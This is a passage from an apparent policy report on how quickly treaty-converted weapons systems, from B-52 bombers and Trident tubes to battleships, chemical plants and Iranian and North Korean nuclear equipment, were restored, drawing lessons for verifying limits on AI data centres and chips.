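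The figures for a site that was only powered off are the least certain because they rest on judgement. Staff would have to check the cooling system for leaks, replace dead batteries and failed parts, and start the racks in stages. Nvidia and xAI took 19 days to go from the first rack to training at Colossus 1, so a maintained site with every rack already in place should need no more than that.

In the fast case, an emptied site would take the same 19 days to return to AI work. In the slow case, it would take the 150 days that Epoch AI normally assumes between a finished roof and first operation, which covers the interior work, the racks and the network. If the owner has to buy chips, delivery adds about half a year, unless it overlaps with this work. China could also refill one site, since the 278,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase of Colossus 2 equal about four months of Huawei's expected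 output for 2026. A state replacing its whole stock would wait far longer.

The fast cases for a stripped site come from the two Colossus builds and rely on gas turbines. Without turbines, a government that jumped the queue for transformers could expect to wait a little over a year. The slow cases assume that the government waits its turn, which is unlikely if it believes it is in a race. If a site had lost both its chips and its power equipment, the owner could replace them at the same time, so the total delay would be the longer of the two.

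A state with 278,000 H100-equivalents could train a model to match Grok 4 about ten weeks after deciding to reopen a maintained site. It would take eight to thirteen months if the state had to install new chips, and six to ten months if it had to find emergency power. These times include roughly 52 days of training.

Other governments would also be more likely to notice the last of these, because turbines, transformers and chillers stand outdoors. Epoch AI followed the construction of Colossus 2 largely from commercial satellite images. Governments would get much less warning from a maintained site, since little would change outside until the cooling fans started.

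## Whether converted nuclear weapon systems can be converted back

No government has yet converted a data centre under a treaty, so these restart times are engineering estimates. But the United States has converted nuclear weapon systems under New START, which expired on 5 February 2026. By then the US military had made 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers unable to use nuclear weapons, without scrapping the submarines or the aircraft. By late 2026 the government had money to reopen the tubes and legal authority to restore the bombers, but there was no public sign that it had done either.

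### Cutting up bombers under START I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, limiting each country to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. A protocol set out how to destroy the surplus. To eliminate a missile silo, a country had to blow it up to a depth of at least six metres or dig it out to eight. To eliminate a submarine's launch tubes, the country had to remove either the whole missile section or the tubes and the hull around them.

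For a bomber, workers had to cut off the tail, remove the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two, away from the joints where mechanics could have reassembled it. At an air base in the Arizona desert, the US Air Force cut up 365 B-52s with a six-tonne blade dropped from a crane. It left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them.

START I required countries to destroy surplus missiles from mobile launchers, which a crew could hide and fire from almost anywhere. But countries could store most surplus missiles from silos and submarines, because these were of little use once their launchers were gone.

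New START, which took effect in 2011, was less strict. Each country could choose its own method as long as the converted launcher or bomber could no longer do what the treaty limited. It then had to show the result to the other side, and inspectors could check converted items on later visits. The Air Force only had to saw off the tails of 39 retired B-52Gs to eliminate them.

This freedom suited the United States because it wanted to keep using much of the equipment. Under START I's rules, the Navy couldn't have eliminated a few tubes on a submarine without cutting open the hull. New START allowed it to disable those tubes and keep the submarine on patrol.

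### The submarine tubes

The Navy has 14 Ohio-class submarines, each built with 24 launch tubes for Trident nuclear missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*, the Navy deactivated four tubes on each boat. That reduced the total number of active tubes from 336 to 280.

Steam pushes a Trident missile out of its tube and up to the surface before the missile's engine ignites. A gas generator below the missile makes the steam from water. In the converted tubes, technicians reportedly removed the gas generators and bolted the covers shut. An inspector could see that a tube in that state couldn't launch a missile, but the tube was still in the submarine.

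### The bombers

The 41 converted bombers were B-52Hs, the only model of B-52 still flying. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* announced that the first of 30 operational aircraft was finished at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) says the work began by September 2015 and ended by March 2017. Thirty of the bombers are still in service, ten are in long-term storage, and the Air Force lost one in an accident.

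TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes the best public description of the conversion, which is in a letter that Russia sent to the United States in 2018. Mechanics removed the crew's switch for enabling nuclear weapons with a code, along with its connection box, and fitted a plate where the switch had been. They also removed some cable connectors and capped the loose wires. They did not change the engines, the airframe or the racks for ordinary bombs.

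Inspectors who boarded a converted bomber could see the plate and the capped wires. The conversion was also meant to be visible from outside the aircraft. Before the work began, the head of Global Strike Command told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people would be able to tell which aircraft the Air Force had modified. TWZ notes that B-52Hs that can still carry nuclear weapons have two prominent antennas on the rear fuselage.

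### Russia's complaint

On 5 February 2018, the deadline for meeting New START's limits, Russia told the United States that it could not confirm that the American conversions had worked. Scappatura and Tanter think that, for the bombers, this referred to electronics in the weapons bay, which inspectors could not test. More generally, Russian officials argued that inspectors could check whether the Americans had followed the conversion procedure, but not whether the conversions could be reversed.

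The complaint was about whether the United States was within the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and the United States declared exactly 800. If the 56 tubes and 41 bombers had still counted, it would have been 97 over the limit.

American officials maintained that the conversions complied with the treaty. New START required that a converted tube or bomber be unable to perform its old role, but it didn't require the change to be permanent. On that reading, both governments could be right, since a bomber that can't use nuclear weapons now might be able to use them again after some work.

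Later American statements support Russia's point about reversibility. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank close to the Air Force, called the partial conversion "a hedge against future uncertainty". He expected that most of the wiring was still in place and that mechanics could put the missing parts back. Brian Knight, an official in the Air Force's B-52 office, said the work was relatively easy and the Air Force knew how to do it.

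The two countries never publicly settled the dispute, but in 2021 they extended the treaty for a final five years. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russian inspectors therefore could not look inside a converted bomber or at a disabled tube for almost six years.

The United States could still count launchers using satellites and other intelligence. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, testified two days before it ended that Russia had stayed within its limits, and that American intelligence had confirmed this without inspections (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment*, 2026).

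### What the United States has done since February 2026

The treaty's end didn't start an immediate rush. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal in which the two sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. American preparations for reversing the conversions had started earlier, and they differ between the tubes and the bombers:

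| Stage | Submarine tubes | B-52H bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from Congress | Funds usable from 1 March 2026 | Authority granted in December 2024 |
| Money | $122 million allocated | About $4.5 million, by an Air Force estimate |
| Method | Still to be developed in early 2026 | Known, according to the Air Force |
| Order to go ahead | None announced | None announced |
| Finished work | None publicly known | None publicly known |

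The money for the tubes is in the Pentagon's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*, which sets out how the military intends to spend a large one-off grant from Congress. The plan adds $62 million to the $60 million in the Navy's regular budget. This would pay to repair and replace parts of the tubes, and for engineers to develop and test a "removal procedure". The plan also covers railcars for moving missiles and help for suppliers of ageing parts.

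The $122 million comes to about $2.2 million for each of the 56 tubes, but that isn't a reliable price for reopening one. Some of the money may go to railcars and suppliers, and the final work on the submarines could need more. The Pentagon gives no completion date and says only that the spending should allow a rapid response if New START expires. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*, the Pentagon's documents on the grant date from 23 February 2026, so the Navy still had to work out how to undo its conversion about eight years after completing it.

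Naval officers continued to count 20 tubes per submarine. In March, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, gave the total as 280, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October article by a Navy officer, also gives 20 operational tubes per submarine.

The Navy would also need missiles for any tubes it reopened. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, told Congress that building more of the current Tridents is "not practical", because some parts are obsolete and the industry that made them has shrunk. A new version won't enter service until 2039. Until then, the Navy could fill the tubes only with missiles it already has, and it needs some of those for the Columbia-class submarines that will replace the Ohios. The Federation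 of American Scientists estimated that the reopened tubes could hold 56 missiles with 448 warheads, but thought the United States was unlikely to reopen them because the submarines were so close to replacement.

A defence law that President Joe Biden signed in December 2024 allows the Air Force to convert the bombers back. If it does, it must start within 30 days of the treaty's end and finish by 31 December 2029. Scappatura and Tanter stress that the restoration isn't automatic, although the summary of their article describes it as mandated by Congress.

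In June 2025 the commander of the Air Force's nuclear forces said that those forces were ready to add capacity to the bombers if directed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). After the treaty ended, a spokesperson told TWZ that the Air Force could convert the whole B-52 fleet "if directed by the President". TWZ found that the government had announced no specific plans to enlarge the nuclear arsenal. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in April, a Pentagon official said that a review of nuclear strategy was under way.

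The Air Force's estimate of $4.5 million for about 30 bombers comes to $150,000 each, or the price of five H100s in 2025. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, disagrees, saying that restoring the bombers would cost a great deal of money. Neither claim has been tested on an aircraft. The congressional deadline allows almost four years, but the physical work could take much less time. The Air Force converted 41 bombers in under two years, so if restoring one takes about as long as converting it, 30 would take little more than a year. Mechanics would have to fit this work around installing the new engines and radars the B-52s are already due to get.

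Restoring the bombers would also add less firepower than one might expect from the number of aircraft. The United States has 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, which can each carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, or 920 in total. Scappatura and Tanter put the missile stock at about 500, which is too few to fill the existing bombers. Thirty more bombers would raise the capacity to 1,520 but add no missiles, although they would give commanders more aircraft and bases to choose from.

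### The quicker way past the limits

The United States could exceed New START's old limits without reversing any conversion. Many of its missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold, and the military kept the spare warheads in storage. Knox (2026) estimates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more weapons within weeks by drawing on such reserves, and could double their deployed forces within a few years. The Federation of American Scientists thinks extra warheads alone could roughly double the number on American submarines, to about 1,920.

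Since February 2026, the American government has had little reason to hurry to convert the tubes and bombers back, because it had a faster option and the conversions kept only a modest part of its strength out of use. Its slow start therefore doesn't show that the conversions were hard to undo.

A state could take a similar shortcut with AI hardware. Suppose an agreement required states to remove the networking equipment from half their data centres but let the other half keep running for permitted work. A state that left the agreement could start training in the working half on the first day and rebuild the rest later. Its breakout time would depend on the hardware it could use soonest, however thoroughly it had converted the other sites.

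### Comparing launchers with AI chips

A converted B-52H resembles a data centre converted to declared uses, because each keeps its main capability. The bomber can still fly thousands of kilometres with a heavy load, and the cluster can still do as many calculations a second as before. If anything, the cluster is easier to return to its forbidden use. Before the bomber can fly a nuclear mission, the Air Force has to refit the removed parts, certify the aircraft, train the crew and bring a warhead out of a guarded store. A cluster with its network intact needs only software and data, which its operators can copy from elsewhere.

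A state may also gain more from reversing the conversion of a cluster than of bombers. Restoring 30 bombers would add to the 46 that can already carry nuclear weapons, whereas putting a large cluster back to training might give a state a capability that no other country has.

Destroying chips looks much less permanent than cutting up bombers. Boeing built its last B-52 in 1962 and no longer has a production line for it, so the Air Force cannot replace the ones it cut up. Submarines are nearly as hard to replace. The Navy plans to build at least 12 Columbia-class boats with 16 missile tubes each, which will give it 192 tubes in place of 280, and it expects this to take many years. AI chip factories, by contrast, could replace half of the world's compute stock in about five months at the current rate of growth. The lasting effect of START I's eliminations therefore depended as much on the lack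 of new production as on the destruction itself.

Bombers are also much easier to count than chips. A B-52 is 48 metres long and has a serial number on its tail, and the Air Force has 76 of them in service. The world has around 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 5 per cent error would be a million of them. Satellites could confirm that a bomber in the desert was in pieces, but they couldn't show how many chips had gone into a shredded pile.

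Unlike missile launchers, AI chips earn money, so their owners have a strong reason to prefer conversion. But the owners could earn more if the restrictions disappeared, and they would lobby for that from the day the agreement took effect, making conversion less likely to last. The Air Force would gain nothing comparable by secretly making a conventional B-52 nuclear-capable again.

Despite these differences, Russia's complaint applies at least as strongly to AI hardware. An inspector can confirm that a machine lacks a part or is running permitted software, but that gives little assurance about what its owner could do a month later. Under New START, the United States chose its own conversion method, and it chose one that could be reversed. A state that wants to keep its data centres ready for a future race would have the same reason to choose a conversion that is easy to reverse. An AI agreement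 would do better to follow START I and specify the method before anyone signs, along with how long an independent team took to reverse it in a trial.

Such a method should probably remove something the state can't replace. A lack of Trident missiles would delay the Navy longer than a bolted cover would, because the Navy can unbolt the cover but can't buy more of the current missiles. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is high-bandwidth memory, but it shares a package with the processor, so a state could give it up only by giving up the chips too.

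## What happened to warships, chemical plants and nuclear equipment that treaties destroyed or converted

Older agreements are a harder test of destruction and conversion than New START, because governments later left or broke them and tried to get their weapons back. Since 1922, states have promised to scrap battleships, close chemical weapons plants, remove centrifuges and disable reactors. Governments that tried to reverse these steps usually recovered equipment they had only removed or stored, often within months of deciding to, but rarely recovered parts they had destroyed and could not easily replace.

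### Scrapping battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Japan kept ten. It abandoned fourteen others that it had started or planned, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) sets out two stages for scrapping the first group of ships. Within six months, a navy had to make each ship useless for war by removing or destroying its guns, turret machinery, range-finders, ammunition, torpedo tubes and radio. It also had to remove either all the main engines or the conning tower and all the side armour. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. An AI agreement could copy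 these two stages by having states pull the chips out of their servers within weeks and shred them later, under inspection.

Article XIII of the treaty prohibited turning a scrapped ship back into a warship. A sunken ship was unlikely to return to service, but a navy could still build a new one, so the treaty also banned most new capital ships for about ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the ban to the end of 1936. Even after the ban ended, replacements took years to build. Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and commissioned it four years later.

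To save money, the Washington treaty let each country convert two of the ships it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. In 1922 few naval officers thought a carrier could replace a battleship, but in December 1941 the *Akagi* and *Kaga* were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. By then carriers, the permitted use, had become more dangerous than the battleships the treaty restricted. Inference could likewise become more dangerous than the uses an AI agreement restricts if the models being run become able to do AI research.

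### The *Hiei*

The London treaty required the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of nine more capital ships, but each country could keep one of them for training. Japan chose the *Hiei*, a battlecruiser from 1914. The treaty text, which the naval history site NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, lists what such a ship had to lose:

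- the main guns and turrets, except for three turrets
- the conning tower and the side armour between the first and last turrets
- the torpedo tubes
- all boilers beyond those needed for 18 knots
- any ammunition not needed for target practice

The *Hiei* had four turrets with two guns each, so she kept three-quarters of her main guns, but she lost most of her engine power. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and she had been built for 27.5 knots, so 18 knots took only about 28 per cent of her original power.

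The treaty required Japan to remove the guns and armour but not to destroy them. If a navy wanted to keep a smaller warship as a hulk, however, it had to damage the turbines, gearing and propeller shafts "beyond repair". The negotiators therefore knew how to disable a ship permanently, and chose not to require this for the training ships.

Both naval treaties expired at the end of 1936. The US Naval Historical Center's *Hiei (Battlecruiser, Training Ship and Battleship, 1914-1942)* says that the ship entered the Kure dockyard in 1936 and returned to service as a battleship in early 1940. A newspaper report from the time says the work began in 1937, so the reversal took about three years. The dockyard did much more than restore what the treaty had removed. It lengthened the hull and fitted new machinery that gave the ship a speed of more than 30 knots, faster than it had ever been. Nobody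 tried replacing only the missing turret, armour and boilers, which might have been quicker.

Rebuilding the *Hiei* took three years, not much less than the four it took to build the *Yamato*. But the conversion had saved Japan from having to build a new hull and most of a ship's guns, and Japan could rebuild the *Hiei* while other yards and slipways worked on new ships. Japan was also modernising the *Hiei*'s three sister ships at the same time, so its engineers had the drawings and recent practice on nearly identical ships.

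In January 1938 the Manawatu Standard's *Rearming of Battleships* (1938) relayed a London report that Japan was rearming the *Hiei*, and that some people wanted Britain to respond by rearming its own training ship, the *Iron Duke*. Britain never rearmed it. Other countries had about two years' warning but could not stop Japan, which was no longer bound by any treaty.

Japan turned the *Hiei* back into a battleship, but Britain and the United States did not do the same with their training ships, the *Iron Duke* and the *Wyoming*. Those ships had given up the same kinds of equipment as the *Hiei*, and both countries had large shipyards. The treaty had left all three governments able to reverse the conversion, but only Japan thought it worth doing. The *Hiei* was the better candidate because her hull suited high speed, and a fast battleship could escort carriers.

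### Destroying or converting chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter about conversion. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy the plants that made them or convert them to peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. By August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), 14 states had declared 97 such plants. States had destroyed 74 and converted 23.

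The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires states to destroy a weapons plant's buildings as well as its equipment. A state that wanted to convert a plant instead needed the approval of the convention's members. The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the part of the convention that governs these plants, required the state to justify the conversion, list the equipment it would keep, and explain how its plan would prevent a "standby" capability to make weapons. Inspectors visited the plant before the members decided, and work could begin only after the state had signed an agreement on how inspectors would check the conversion.

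The main test, in Article V(14), is that a converted plant must be "not more capable of being reconverted" into a weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that doesn't handle Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Schedule 1 lists the chemicals the convention treats as most dangerous, such as nerve agents, which have little or no peaceful use.

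To meet the test, the state had to destroy all the specialised equipment, including the main production line and anything else built to a higher standard than ordinary chemical factories need, for example to contain very toxic substances. It also had to remove any features that made the building different from a normal factory. Afterwards, it could not use the plant to make highly toxic chemicals unless the OPCW's Executive Council found that doing so posed no risk.

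The convention also required states to list the spare parts for their specialised equipment and to report any production equipment they had sent to or received from other countries since 1946. While a closed plant awaited destruction, its owner could do only the maintenance needed for safety and could not replace any process equipment.

Some states needed to use a weapons plant temporarily to destroy their chemical weapons. The convention required that restarting weapons production at such a plant take at least as long as it would at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. This is the closest that any of these agreements comes to writing a restart time into law, although it sets no number of months.

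### Inspections after conversion

For ten years after a conversion, inspectors may enter the plant at any time, look at every area and item of equipment, and take samples. The state must report on the plant's activities every year. After ten years, the Executive Council decides what inspections should continue.

The OPCW (2018) reported that inspectors were still visiting former weapons plants in Russia in 2017, twenty years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The only plants still awaiting destruction were in Iraq and Syria, so the Russian plants must already have been destroyed or converted. By then the OPCW had certified all 23 conversions.

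None of the 23 converted plants is publicly known to have gone back to making chemical weapons. This record is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rules prevented a return to production. Most of the states had lost interest in chemical weapons before they joined the treaty, and a government that wanted them again would be unwise to use a building that inspectors knew well.

Syria shows how a state could evade the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of everything it had declared, including more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after the country joined. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors learned of many more sites. More than 100 may have been involved in the programme, according to the OPCW (2026),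 and inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025. Any member state could have demanded a short-notice inspection in the years before the government fell, but no state has ever done so, in Syria or elsewhere.

If states destroyed AI chips in stages, a state that destroyed its hardware faster than its rival would be weaker for a time. The convention dealt with the same problem for plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals by dividing their destruction into three periods over ten years and measuring progress by production capacity, not by the number of plants. States with more capacity than an agreed level had to destroy the excess in equal steps during the first two periods, so the larger programmes shrank first and every state came down to a similar level before destroying the rest. The equivalent for AI chips would be to cut the largest stocks first, measured in H100-equivalents. The United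 States would probably resist this because it would have to give up the most.

### Whether an AI data centre could pass the chemical plant test

An AI data centre's specialised equipment is its chips and the fast links between them. A data centre that keeps this equipment fails the test, even if the state promises to use it only for declared purposes. Its staff could start a forbidden training run by loading different software, whereas an ordinary factory or office building would first need thousands of chips.

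A data centre could pass if its owner destroyed the AI chips, removed the liquid cooling and high-power racks, and refilled the building with ordinary servers for websites and storage. Leaving the cooling and racks in place would make the site easier to convert than a factory. By the estimates given earlier, an emptied site could return to AI work in as little as three weeks if chips were available, whereas xAI needed about four months to turn a former factory into its first Colossus site. The data centre could keep its building and grid connection, since many factories have those too.

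The test depends on which sites negotiators compare the converted data centre with. If they compared it with any other lawful data centre, and the agreement let those keep their AI chips, every converted site would pass. The chemical convention avoids this by excluding plants that handle Schedule 1 chemicals from the comparison. An AI agreement would similarly have to exclude sites with AI chips.

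The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, comparable to their access at converted chemical plants, at least until monitoring devices can replace some of the visits. But it keeps the kind of equipment that the chemical convention would destroy. The monitored data centres have more in common with the small laboratories where the convention lets states make Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine, research and testing protective gear. A state may hold no more than a tonne of these chemicals in total, and its main laboratory may use reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each and 500 litres altogether, which limits how much the laboratory could make if it broke the rules. The draft limits the size of a training run but not the size of a monitored data centre, so a state that expelled the inspectors would still have all of its computing power.

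Inspectors would also find it harder to discover past violations at a data centre than at a converted chemical plant. OPCW inspectors may take samples anywhere in a converted plant to look for traces of banned chemicals and what they break down into. A training run leaves nothing comparable in the building, because the chips' memory is lost when the power goes off and the finished model may already be on a disk somewhere else.

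### Iran's stored centrifuges

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran put most of its centrifuges in storage but filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, including roughly 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m model. It agreed to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of the older IR-1s, at its Natanz plant. It moved the surplus machines to an underground hall there, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them. The deal allowed Iran to take machines out of storage to replace broken ones, which gave it a legitimate reason to keep them.

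As the 2015 nuclear deal required, Iran turned Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, into a research centre. It stopped enriching uranium there, but 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges stayed in place.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them one at a time, partly to press the other governments for relief from American sanctions. It started with the equipment that was easiest to use. In November 2019 it announced that it would put uranium gas into the centrifuges at Fordow, and it began enriching uranium there within days.

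Bringing back the stored machines took longer. In November 2020 Iran began feeding uranium to a first group of 174 IR-2ms in the underground plant at Natanz. A law passed in December ordered the government to install at least 1,000. By April 2021 the IAEA had found six groups with up to 1,044 IR-2ms installed, though not all were running yet. An IR-2m has the capacity of perhaps four or five IR-1s, so these machines alone could have roughly doubled the capacity that the deal had left at Natanz.

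In February 2023 Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days, down from about 12 months in 2018. The stored centrifuges explain only part of the change. Iran had also accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade, and built newer centrifuges. It could build them because the deal had left its centrifuge industry largely intact.

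Inspectors were in Iran while it reinstalled the centrifuges, and they reported each step promptly. This gave other governments time to respond but did not stop Iran. In February 2021 Iran ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and in 2022 it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. After that, the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, so inspectors would have had to do a new count even if Iran had returned to the old limits.

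### The Arak reactor

The heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Its most important part was the calandria, a large steel vessel crossed by tubes that would hold the fuel. In January 2016 Iran removed the calandria and filled its openings with concrete, and the IAEA confirmed that the vessel was unusable. Iran kept the building and agreed to install, with foreign help, a redesigned core that would produce much less plutonium.

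In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the tubes. He said Iran had not told the other side because they would have asked for concrete in those tubes too. Outsiders never had a public opportunity to check his story, and Iran would also have needed a new vessel to put the tubes in.

In July 2019 President Hassan Rouhani threatened to return the Arak reactor to its original design, but Iran continued slowly with the new design, and the IAEA kept reporting no work on the old one. The reactor had still not operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran had poured the concrete.

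Arak therefore stayed out of use far longer than the centrifuges, but the concrete was probably not the only reason. Iran's centrifuges already gave it a faster route to bomb material, so it had little need for plutonium. It was also getting foreign help with the new design and would have lost that help by going back to the old one. If Iran had badly wanted the original reactor, its engineers might have built another vessel in a few years.

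An AI agreement would have the same gap if its register listed finished chips but not stored processors and high-bandwidth memory. The declaration would have to cover spare parts too, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### North Korea's cooling tower

On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign television crews. The small reactor could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. The explosion was the most visible part of a disablement programme that North Korea had agreed with five other countries. American negotiators wanted measures that would take about a year to undo. The programme also included cutting cooling pipes and removing some 8,000 used fuel rods from the reactor. The reactor building and its graphite core remained.

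The agreement broke down over how to verify North Korea's declaration, and in April 2009 the government expelled the inspectors. Less than two weeks later, it announced that it had begun extracting plutonium from the used fuel rods. Removing the rods had disabled the reactor, but also left them ready for the plutonium separation plant, which North Korea still had. Chips removed from a data centre and stored in a warehouse could similarly be ready to install elsewhere.

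North Korea also repurposed a building that the agreement covered. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges in the Yongbyon plant that had made the reactor's fuel. Inspectors had worked there until April 2009, so North Korea had installed the centrifuges in at most 19 months. It had probably made or bought many of them earlier, in places that inspectors never saw.

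The reactor stayed shut until 2013. On 2 April that year, North Korea said it would restart the reactor, and by late August satellite images showed steam and the IAEA saw signs of cooling water flowing out. North Korea never rebuilt the cooling tower and instead cooled the reactor with river water, using a new pumping system built for another reactor next door.

North Korea restarted the reactor more than five years after demolishing its cooling tower, but the gap is a poor measure of how long the work took, because North Korea doesn't seem to have been trying for most of that time. Once it had announced the restart, it needed less than five months, although it may have done some of the preparation earlier. The demolition worked well on television but was a poor way to delay a restart, since a reactor can get rid of its heat in other ways. Destroying the cooling towers and transformers outside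 a data centre would also look dramatic but be a poor way to delay a restart.

### What predicted reversal

The cases differ in whether the state destroyed the part that was hardest to replace, and whether it still had spares or a way to make more:

| Item | Hardest part to replace | Spares or production | Inspection when reversal began | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hiei* | Hull and most guns kept | Shipyards and gun factories | None | Battleship again after about three years |
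| *Iron Duke* and *Wyoming* | Hull and some guns kept | Shipyards and gun factories | No reversal | Stayed training ships |
| Converted chemical plants | Specialised equipment destroyed | Spares declared, ordinary chemical industry kept | No known reversal | No known return to weapons |
| Iran's centrifuges | Stored or left in place | Centrifuge factories | Yes, reduced later | Back in days at Fordow, within months at Natanz |
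| Arak reactor | Core vessel filled with concrete | Spare tubes, according to Salehi | No reversal | Never operated |
| Yongbyon reactor | Core kept | Fuel and other nuclear plants | None | Restarted within five months of the announcement |

Destroying the scarce part has the best record. States recovered the *Hiei*, the centrifuges and the Yongbyon reactor, which still had their scarce parts, but did not recover Arak or the converted chemical plants, whose scarce parts had been destroyed. However, there are only a few cases, and a government that agrees to destroy something may already want it less. The *Iron Duke* and *Wyoming* stayed converted for about 15 years, until they were sold for scrap, which shows that a conversion can also last simply because the owner has no reason to reverse it.

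Whether a country could build replacements mattered nearly as much. Scrapping battleships had a lasting effect partly because the same treaties stopped navies from building new ones. Iran, by contrast, could still make centrifuges, so destroying the ones it had stored would have delayed it only until its factories replaced them.

Continued inspection was the weakest of the three predictors. Iran brought its centrifuges back while inspectors watched, and newspapers reported on the *Hiei* without any inspectors. Inspection was more useful for revealing what states still had. Syria's first declaration was false, so destroying everything on it left a working weapons programme behind.

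Because companies mass-produce AI chips, shredding them destroys the scarce part only if states also close or tightly limit the factories.
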